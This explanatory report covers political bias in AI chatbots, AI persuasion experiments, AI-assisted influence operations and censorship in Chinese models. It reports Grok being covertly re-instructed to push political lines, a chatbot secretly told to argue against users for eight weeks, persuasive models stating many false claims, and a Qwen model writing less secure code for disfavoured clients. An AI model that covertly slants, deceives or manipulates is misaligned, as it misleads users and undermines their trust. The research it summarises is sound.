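On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated posts on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

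In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. The company later blamed other instructions, active for about 16 hours, under which Grok was not to fear offending people and was to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. That month, users also noticed from the searches the service displayed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the instructions again.

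These explanations describe mistakes or rogue employees, but Musk has also openly called for changes. In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, which Musk often warns about. New York Times reporters described this exchange. They also asked Grok a set of political questions under successive versions of its system prompt and found that its answers had moved to the right on many of them.

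People discovered all these changes because the results were bizarre or because Grok displayed its instructions or searches. A small change in post-training would leave no such trace, so the known cases are probably the clumsiest, but not necessarily the most influential.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers found about 1,240 extra tokens, or small pieces of text, in a request they sent to Grok through its interface for developers. They could not read or remove this text. It might contain political instructions, but it might equally contain routine ones for searching the web.

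### How researchers measure slant

In a paired-prompt test, researchers give a model the same task twice with the politics reversed, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. They compare the answers for length, quality and willingness to help. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and used its own model, Claude, to grade the results. A pair counted as even-handed if the model engaged equally well with both requests.

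| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test, graded it and took part in it, so small differences mean little. It checked the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with Claude 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with one another about 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they learned the same bias from similar text.

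OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

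OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so this figure would be tiny even if a noticeable share of its political answers were slanted.

Researchers can also force a model to take sides. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the American midterm elections. Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The models could search the web and answered three times for each of 479 races. The totals below come from figures in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

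| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

In the widely reported figures, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. Across all answers, GPT still chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok still chose the Republican 66% of the time.

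The two leans seem to have different origins. In a smaller test of 30 races without web search, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok refused to choose 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was largely in its parameters, whereas Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. Begeek reported that with search on, 39% of Grok's answers drew on a conservative Christian voter guide and 41% on posts from X. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

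This evidence doesn't prove that either company wanted its model to favour a party. Musk has spent more than $445 million on Republican candidates, which gives him a motive, but a search system that relies heavily on X could produce the same pattern without any instruction from him.

The forced question also differs from ordinary use. The public ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer it, although Parikh said simple prompts could get around the refusals. OpenAI told reporters the test did not reflect what people normally see in ChatGPT.

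A study of real accounts supports OpenAI on this point. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people in five states ask their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last days before the election, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation.

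These Princeton researchers did find that, with memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.1 standard deviations. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that ChatGPT may do slightly more to confirm users' political views than to change them.

### Why there is no agreed neutral point

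The tests disagree partly because they measure different kinds of neutrality. Anthropic's measures whether a model helps both sides equally, so a model could pass while favouring one party whenever it is forced to choose. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, while a later version of Grok favoured Republicans by 11 to one in Convovo's.

Convovo's test also has no obvious perfect score. A model that chose each party half the time would be balanced overall but would give voters arbitrary advice. One that backed the likely winner would favour whichever party already held the seat. Refusing to choose avoids both problems, but refusals can also be political. The Oversight Board found that models refused to help criticise some governments more often than others.

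The two principles in Trump's order can also conflict. If the evidence on a disputed subject, such as the causes of climate change, supports one party's position, an accurate answer will look partisan to the other party. Giving both positions equal space would be less accurate. Judging neutrality by public opinion has a similar problem, and the middle of public opinion differs between the United States, India and France.

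Researchers can detect some bias without agreeing on what counts as neutral. An instruction to ignore criticism of the company's owner is biased by any standard, and so is a model that writes a good speech for one party and a poor one for the other. Publishing the questions, answers and grading rules lets people with different ideas of neutrality score the same model themselves. Convovo's data release allows this.

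### India and Turkey

India came closer than the United States to licensing chatbots. In February 2024 Gemini told a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the technology ministry told large platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after entrepreneurs and investors protested, the ministry dropped the requirement.

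The episode shows that an elected government can be tempted by an approval system similar to China's, and that public criticism can make it retreat. But the pressure may still have had some effect. That month, Google announced that Gemini would not answer many questions about elections, in India or elsewhere, though it described this as a precaution in a year with many elections.

Turkey holds competitive elections, but its government punishes many of its critics. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Prosecutors used existing laws, including the one against insulting the president, so the government needed no new rules for AI.

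### How far the comparison with China holds

The clearest difference between China and the United States is legal compulsion. Every chatbot open to the Chinese public must follow the state's content rules, while an American company can avoid the US government's "unbiased AI principles" by giving up government contracts. The US government does have stronger powers than procurement. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, but it has not used those powers to demand particular political answers. If it made the principles a condition of selling to the public, the two systems would be much more alike.

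American companies are more like China in their secrecy than the American government is. Trump's order is public and encourages disclosure, although GSA's March draft would have allowed secret tests. China also publishes its main rules, but not the lists of words and questions that companies use to apply them. xAI's changes to Grok were as hidden from users as a Chinese filter would be, and easier for one person to make. In China, the orders are at least known to come from officials, whereas users of an American chatbot may not know whether an answer reflects its training data, its safety rules or its owner's opinions.

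Americans who distrust Grok are free to try ChatGPT or download a Chinese model, and Convovo's results suggest that the choice is a real one. China blocks ChatGPT, and the same regulator oversees all of its approved chatbots. Choice protects people less when the models share a bias or the slant is too subtle to notice, and it would also protect them less if companies all adjusted their models to suit the same federal buyer.

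Freedom to criticise may matter most, because it is how people find out about the rest. American researchers tested chatbots during an election campaign and published the results. Civil liberties groups and contractors criticised GSA's clause, and GSA rewrote it. Chinese companies can lobby too, and regulators softened the 2023 rules before adopting them. But no newspaper in China could safely report that chatbots were protecting Xi Jinping. Anthropic was able to sue the president and win a first ruling, though a smaller company that depended on federal contracts might have kept quiet.

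## How well does AI propaganda work on people?

In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a language model can change opinions more than a typical political advert does, but the effects appear to be much smaller outside experiments. Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that investigators have described reached few people, and a chatbot that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks hardly changed their views.

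### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

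After conversations with the leading models of early 2025, people's opinions had shifted about 9 to 12 points more than the control group's. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about seven points, so conversation was considerably more persuasive than a single message.

Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power in pre-training added only 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about equal size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness in a direct comparison.

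The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model from Meta. The small model's effect rose from about six points to nine, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Propagandists could therefore do without a frontier chatbot, though they would still need a model to choose the replies.

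Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasiveness, though many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The most persuasive strategy in the British experiments was to give lots of facts and evidence.

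Many of those facts were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The post-training that made it more persuasive than the older version also made it less accurate. But the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model makes more mistakes when it produces a great many claims.

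In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that their effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

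### What a few points mean, and how long they last

An average shift of ten points could mean that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the rest stayed put, or that everyone moved from 30 to 40 and nobody changed sides.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a newer model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Between 24% and 34% did so after talking to a human persuader.

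The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. The models beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional canvassers by 5.9. The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

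Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the longest follow-up so far. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

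AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, found that AI had a sizeable effect on whether people signed real petitions. In the contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did. But four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on whether people gave again.

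### Eight weeks of secret persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot with web search and voice features, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot followed secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

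The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about ten times as much as the secret persuasion, which shifted them by 0.034. The open conversation changed support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the secret persuasion changed it by one point, which could be due to chance.

The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw an argument, even after the researchers changed the home page to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among users who did see the arguments. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

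The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many users had seen the secret arguments weeks earlier. The secret arguments had a larger effect on people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the subject in the previous day, but it was still well below that of the open conversation.

Users with the secretly persuasive version of the chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

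### What AI did for a Russian news site

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. The site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the operators had failed to delete some of the model's notes, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and Trump.

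After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

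AI therefore seems to have helped the operators produce more propaganda without lowering its quality, although other changes at the site may have contributed. The researchers did not measure how many people read the propaganda. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. But the AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

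### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Chinese company that dates from 2010, when an institute belonging to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, set it up. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of leaked company documents, which suggested that GoLaxy had run AI-driven propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its "GoPro" system collects people's social media posts, builds psychological profiles and writes messages to suit each person.

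The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the research group Doublethink Lab found files on 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. GoLaxy had also profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress, but the Vanderbilt researchers quoted in Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* saw signs of active campaigns only in Asia and the Pacific.

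GoLaxy says it is not affiliated with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that direct government control had not been publicly confirmed, but that the documents indicated work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy collected and wanted to do, but they contain no known measurement of whether it changed anyone's mind. GoLaxy also has a reason to exaggerate its powers, because it sells propaganda. Its main selling point is tailoring messages to each person, the technique that added least to persuasion in the British experiments. The profiles may be more useful for choosing people to target or intimidate than for persuading them.

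### The campaigns OpenAI found in 2026

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations and publishes reports on the operations. It rates many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's material spreads. Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations, devised the scale before he joined the company.

Two of the operations probably came from China and concerned the AI race itself. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls one of them "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips on X blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories. The operators of the other, "Tech and Tariffs", posted cartoons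 attacking Trump's tariffs and American efforts to dominate technology. They told ChatGPT to draw Trump but never Xi Jinping.

Both campaigns got little authentic engagement, and both joined arguments Americans were already having. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites one poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and another in which seven in ten said tariffs had raised the prices they paid. "The debate existed already," Nimmo told reporters. OpenAI wants to build data centres, as CyberScoop points out, so it could gain from blaming foreign propaganda for opposition to them. Its finding that the campaign achieved little is more credible because it does not serve that interest.

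The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

The table compares these campaigns with two others from 2026.

| Operation | Likely origin | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Little or no engagement, all on X | 1 |
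| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Little sign of attention outside its own accounts | 2 |
| Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | False stories in news outlets | 5 |

Trolling Stone, a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, typically got fewer than ten reactions to its Facebook posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) still rates it a 4 on the scale because regional news sites published some of its articles. A high rating means that material reached a new kind of outlet, even if few people read or believed it.

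Dark Clark is the main exception to the record of failure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first level 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. No operation in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, had risen above level 2, according to The Decoder. Dark Clark's Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America that hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but that much of the centre's published work was original research by its staff.

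The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. Some of the evidence for their success comes from these reports, and people reporting to a boss may exaggerate.

The October report also covered an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. The operation's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

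### Why real campaigns do worse than experiments

Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics, but a propagandist has to get people's attention. Social media users can scroll past a cartoon about electricity prices in less than a second. AI also had an advantage over the human debaters because it wrote longer replies faster. A fake account can't send 300-word replies instantly, because it has to pass for a person.

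An unknown account has no reputation either. The Russian and Iranian operators tried to solve this by borrowing the reputations of real researchers and news outlets and by inventing experts. AI could write their material cheaply but could not make readers trust it, which may be why Dark Clark, the highest-rated operation, relied so heavily on people.

In most experiments, nobody counters the AI's arguments, whereas voters in an election also hear from the other side, their friends and the news. This may explain why Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Most American voters already knew a great deal about Trump and had firm opinions of him.

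The record of real campaigns also leaves out any that nobody has detected, and these might be more skilful than the known ones. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and it reports that China's covert operations favour Chinese open-weight models. However, a campaign with an audience of millions would be difficult to hide, so undetected campaigns are more likely to be small or slow than enormous.

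Engagement is also a poor measure when the aim is to silence critics, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it. In February 2026 OpenAI banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to judge such operations, which combine online manipulation with offline coercion.

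### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how reach affects the outcome. The number of people whose minds a campaign changes is

N × r × e × p

where N is the audience it could reach, r is the share it does reach, e is the share of those people who change their minds, and p is the share of that change that lasts until it matters, for example until election day.

Suppose a country has 100 million adults. A covert campaign reaches 10,000 of them, a generous figure for pages with a few hundred followers. A popular chatbot with a slight slant has 50 million users. Assume that each changes the minds of 1% of the people it reaches, the estimate from the eight-week experiment, and that a third of the change lasts.

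| | Covert campaign | Slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country (N) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share reached (r) | 0.01% | 50% |
| Share who change their minds (e) | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the change that lasts (p) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Minds changed | 33 | 167,000 |

The chatbot changes 5,000 times as many minds as the covert campaign, entirely because it reaches more people. Better propaganda would not close this gap. If the campaign were as persuasive as the open conversation about basic income (21%) and the effect never faded, it would still change only 2,100 minds.

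A covert campaign can reach far more people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that Russia's operation during the 2016 US election, which employed 400 people, reached 126 million Facebook users. But that figure includes people who may have barely glanced at a post, so assuming an effect of 1% would be far too high.

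It is much easier to establish how many people the chatbot reaches than how many minds it changes. The 1% is an average over all users, including those who never saw an argument. The experiment's margin of error ran from below zero to 3.7%, so the chatbot could change no minds or about 617,000. How long the effect lasts matters less, because the chatbot would still change 70,000 minds if only 14% of the effect lasted, as in the ten-month follow-up.

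Even 167,000 people are only 0.17% of the country's adults. That is enough to decide a very close election, but not to control what a population believes. Rival chatbots might also cancel each other out if they lean in opposite directions, as GPT and Grok did when Convovo forced them to choose candidates.

### Are the fears overblown?

Sceptics argue that AI has made propaganda easier to produce, but that producing it was never the hard part. Felix Simon summarises this case in the title of an essay cited by Velez and colleagues, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. People who can avoid politics often do. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss these topics less than once in eight weeks. People who raise politics with chatbots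 are probably the most interested in it, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

The main reply is that a trusted assistant, unlike an unknown account, already has its users' attention, and they come to it for answers. It can slant its answers to political questions instead of slipping politics into a conversation about holidays. About 5.75% of the American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which is a lot of opportunities for a chatbot with millions of users.

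The secret instructions in Velez and colleagues' experiment covered only one policy, and the chatbot mostly added brief remarks to conversations about something else. The researchers did not test consistently slanted answers to political questions. Users who already trusted the chatbot changed their views somewhat more than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid slanting their chatbots, since users who notice bias may leave. Independent testers can detect a slanted chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. Commercial pressure and independent testing are both weaker checks in China.

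The eight-week experiment is also relevant to Amodei's prediction of mass persuasion. Participants had used their chatbot for about three months by the end, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that its influence was growing. This is evidence against the idea that small nudges steadily add up, but only when the nudges are occasional remarks from 2026 models.

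## Do Chinese models carry censorship abroad?

Chinese models probably reach far more people abroad than the covert campaigns OpenAI has found, because foreign companies build products on them. Tests show that these models carry some of China's censorship and propaganda with them. How much they carry depends on the model, what developers have changed since downloading it, and the language of the question.

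### How far Chinese models have spread

Most of the adoption involves Alibaba's Qwen, a family of open-weight models. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article, gives figures that Hugging Face published in August.

| On Hugging Face | Qwen | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads in 2026, to August | 2.045 billion | 418 million | 227 million |
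| Models that others have derived from it | 151,448 | 82,506 | about 58,000 |

Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derived models. China Daily describes the download figure as a running total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope, but Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) describes it as the total for only six months.

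None of these figures measures how many people use the models. One company's software may download the same model many times, and a single download can go into a product with millions of users. The number of derived models is better evidence that developers are building on Qwen. According to Constellation Research, developers added about 180 to 210 of these a day in the first seven months of 2026. Other Chinese companies were much less successful at first. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had in the same period.

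American companies use Chinese models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China questioned or obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese models were already widely used but hard to track, because a developer can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Uber also uses Qwen, according to CBS News.

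Elsewhere, developers have built a Brazilian legal research service and a chatbot for Ugandan languages on Qwen. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, used Qwen for a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. The political slant of Qwen's answers clearly hasn't deterred these developers, and ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) makes the same point about Chinese models in general.

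### The American government's tests

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has measured how far Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party. For its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it asked 190 questions on politically sensitive subjects and checked the answers against a list of Party talking points. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did. That ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers were.

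In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and talking points. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average share of talking points that a model agrees with:

score = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ / tᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, tᵢ is the number of talking points for question i, and aᵢ is the number that the model's answer agrees with. If a question has five talking points and the answer agrees with two, that answer scores 40%.

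Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A score of 26% could mean that the model agreed with about a quarter of the talking points in every answer, or with all of them in a quarter of its answers. CAISI calls a high score censorship, but a model that only refused to answer would score zero, because it would agree with no talking points. The Kimi scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because the set of questions was larger.

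CAISI's reports on the main Chinese models of 2026 contain no such scores. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, its assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capability and security, and its work with Britain on Kimi K3 covered hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in August. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for it. The White House had told CAISI in its AI strategy to publish such results "as appropriate".

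CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US is competing with China in AI. When CAISI published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The department therefore had a reason to want DeepSeek to do badly. This makes tests by others more important, though it does not make the result wrong.

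### What other testers found

Most researchers ask Chinese models about China, but the Slovak research institute CEIAS asked four of them the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan in one of the broadest tests, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and human rights. Claude graded each answer from 0 (about the country in question) to 3 (almost entirely Chinese official rhetoric).

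When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. About one in ten of the English answers scored 2 or 3, meaning material about China had replaced much or nearly all of the answer. The table shows the share of such answers for the ten worst-affected topics.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
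|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

The topic of a question mattered much more than the country's relations with China. All four models answered questions about food and geography normally unless they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

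CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and relied on an AI grader. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, whose suppliers may add their own instructions. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models behave on OpenRouter than of what is in their parameters. The differences between languages are probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* summarises a 2026 report on Estonia's security by the country's foreign intelligence service, which accused DeepSeek of concealing key information and inserting Chinese propaganda. When testers asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek's answer referred only vaguely to international concern and added that China had always supported peace. The Estonian service is hardly neutral about China, but CEIAS, which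 took its idea from the report, found a similar pattern across many more countries.

A smaller audit by the non-profit Policy Genome found that DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers repeated Kremlin talking points or included misleading details. The audit used only seven questions, too few to estimate how often this happens.

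The most recent broad test suggests that censorship now takes a less obvious form. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official Chinese positions.

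Ozerov also found Chinese models that criticised China. When asked in English whether China violated human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Chinese models clustered at the pro-China end of his ranking, but they overlapped with other models. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, for example, was less favourable to China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, as Waight and colleagues had found. The difference was much larger for the Chinese models.

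Some slant also appeared in routine work. A few models, including OpenAI's newest image model, used official terms implying that Taiwan belonged to China in tasks that were only loosely political.

Commercial rivals have published harsher results. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha presented a competing model within days.

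These tests found different amounts of censorship, partly because they measured different things. They all found that it is usually stronger in Chinese, which matters for the millions of people outside China who read Chinese. People who ask a current Chinese model about politics in English are less likely to get the Chinese government's position, but they still cannot rely on the model to answer honestly.

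### What stays in a downloaded copy

A downloaded copy of a Chinese model lacks the company's filters but keeps the effects of its training. A test of Qwen3.8-27B by Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, provides the clearest evidence that these effects include censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, describes the test. Interpretic used Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, 113 of which were politically sensitive. Another language model judged that Qwen censored 98 of its 113 answers to the sensitive questions (86.7%). Interpretic did not name the grading model or mention any human checks, and nobody had repeated the test by 1 November. The figure is not comparable with the refusal rates that Pan and Xu reported, because an answer can be censored without being a refusal.

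In May 2025 the research project SpeechMap found that Qwen's open-weight models censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese and only inconsistently in Finnish. Alibaba's commercial version, Qwen-Max, returned many error messages instead of answers, and SpeechMap concluded that the service had an extra layer of censorship. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese information control, also found differences between the online and downloadable versions of Kimi.

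A foreign company that runs a copy of a Chinese model also writes its own instructions for it. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally became less favourable to China when told they were working for a company in the United States. A bank in Chicago and a newspaper in Kuala Lumpur could therefore get different political answers from identical copies.

Politics may affect the code Chinese models write as well as their conversation. The security company Hirundo asked a Qwen programming model to build the same web service for different clients, changing only the sentence that named the client. Known attacks worked on 70% of the programs it wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group exposed private data to other users, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

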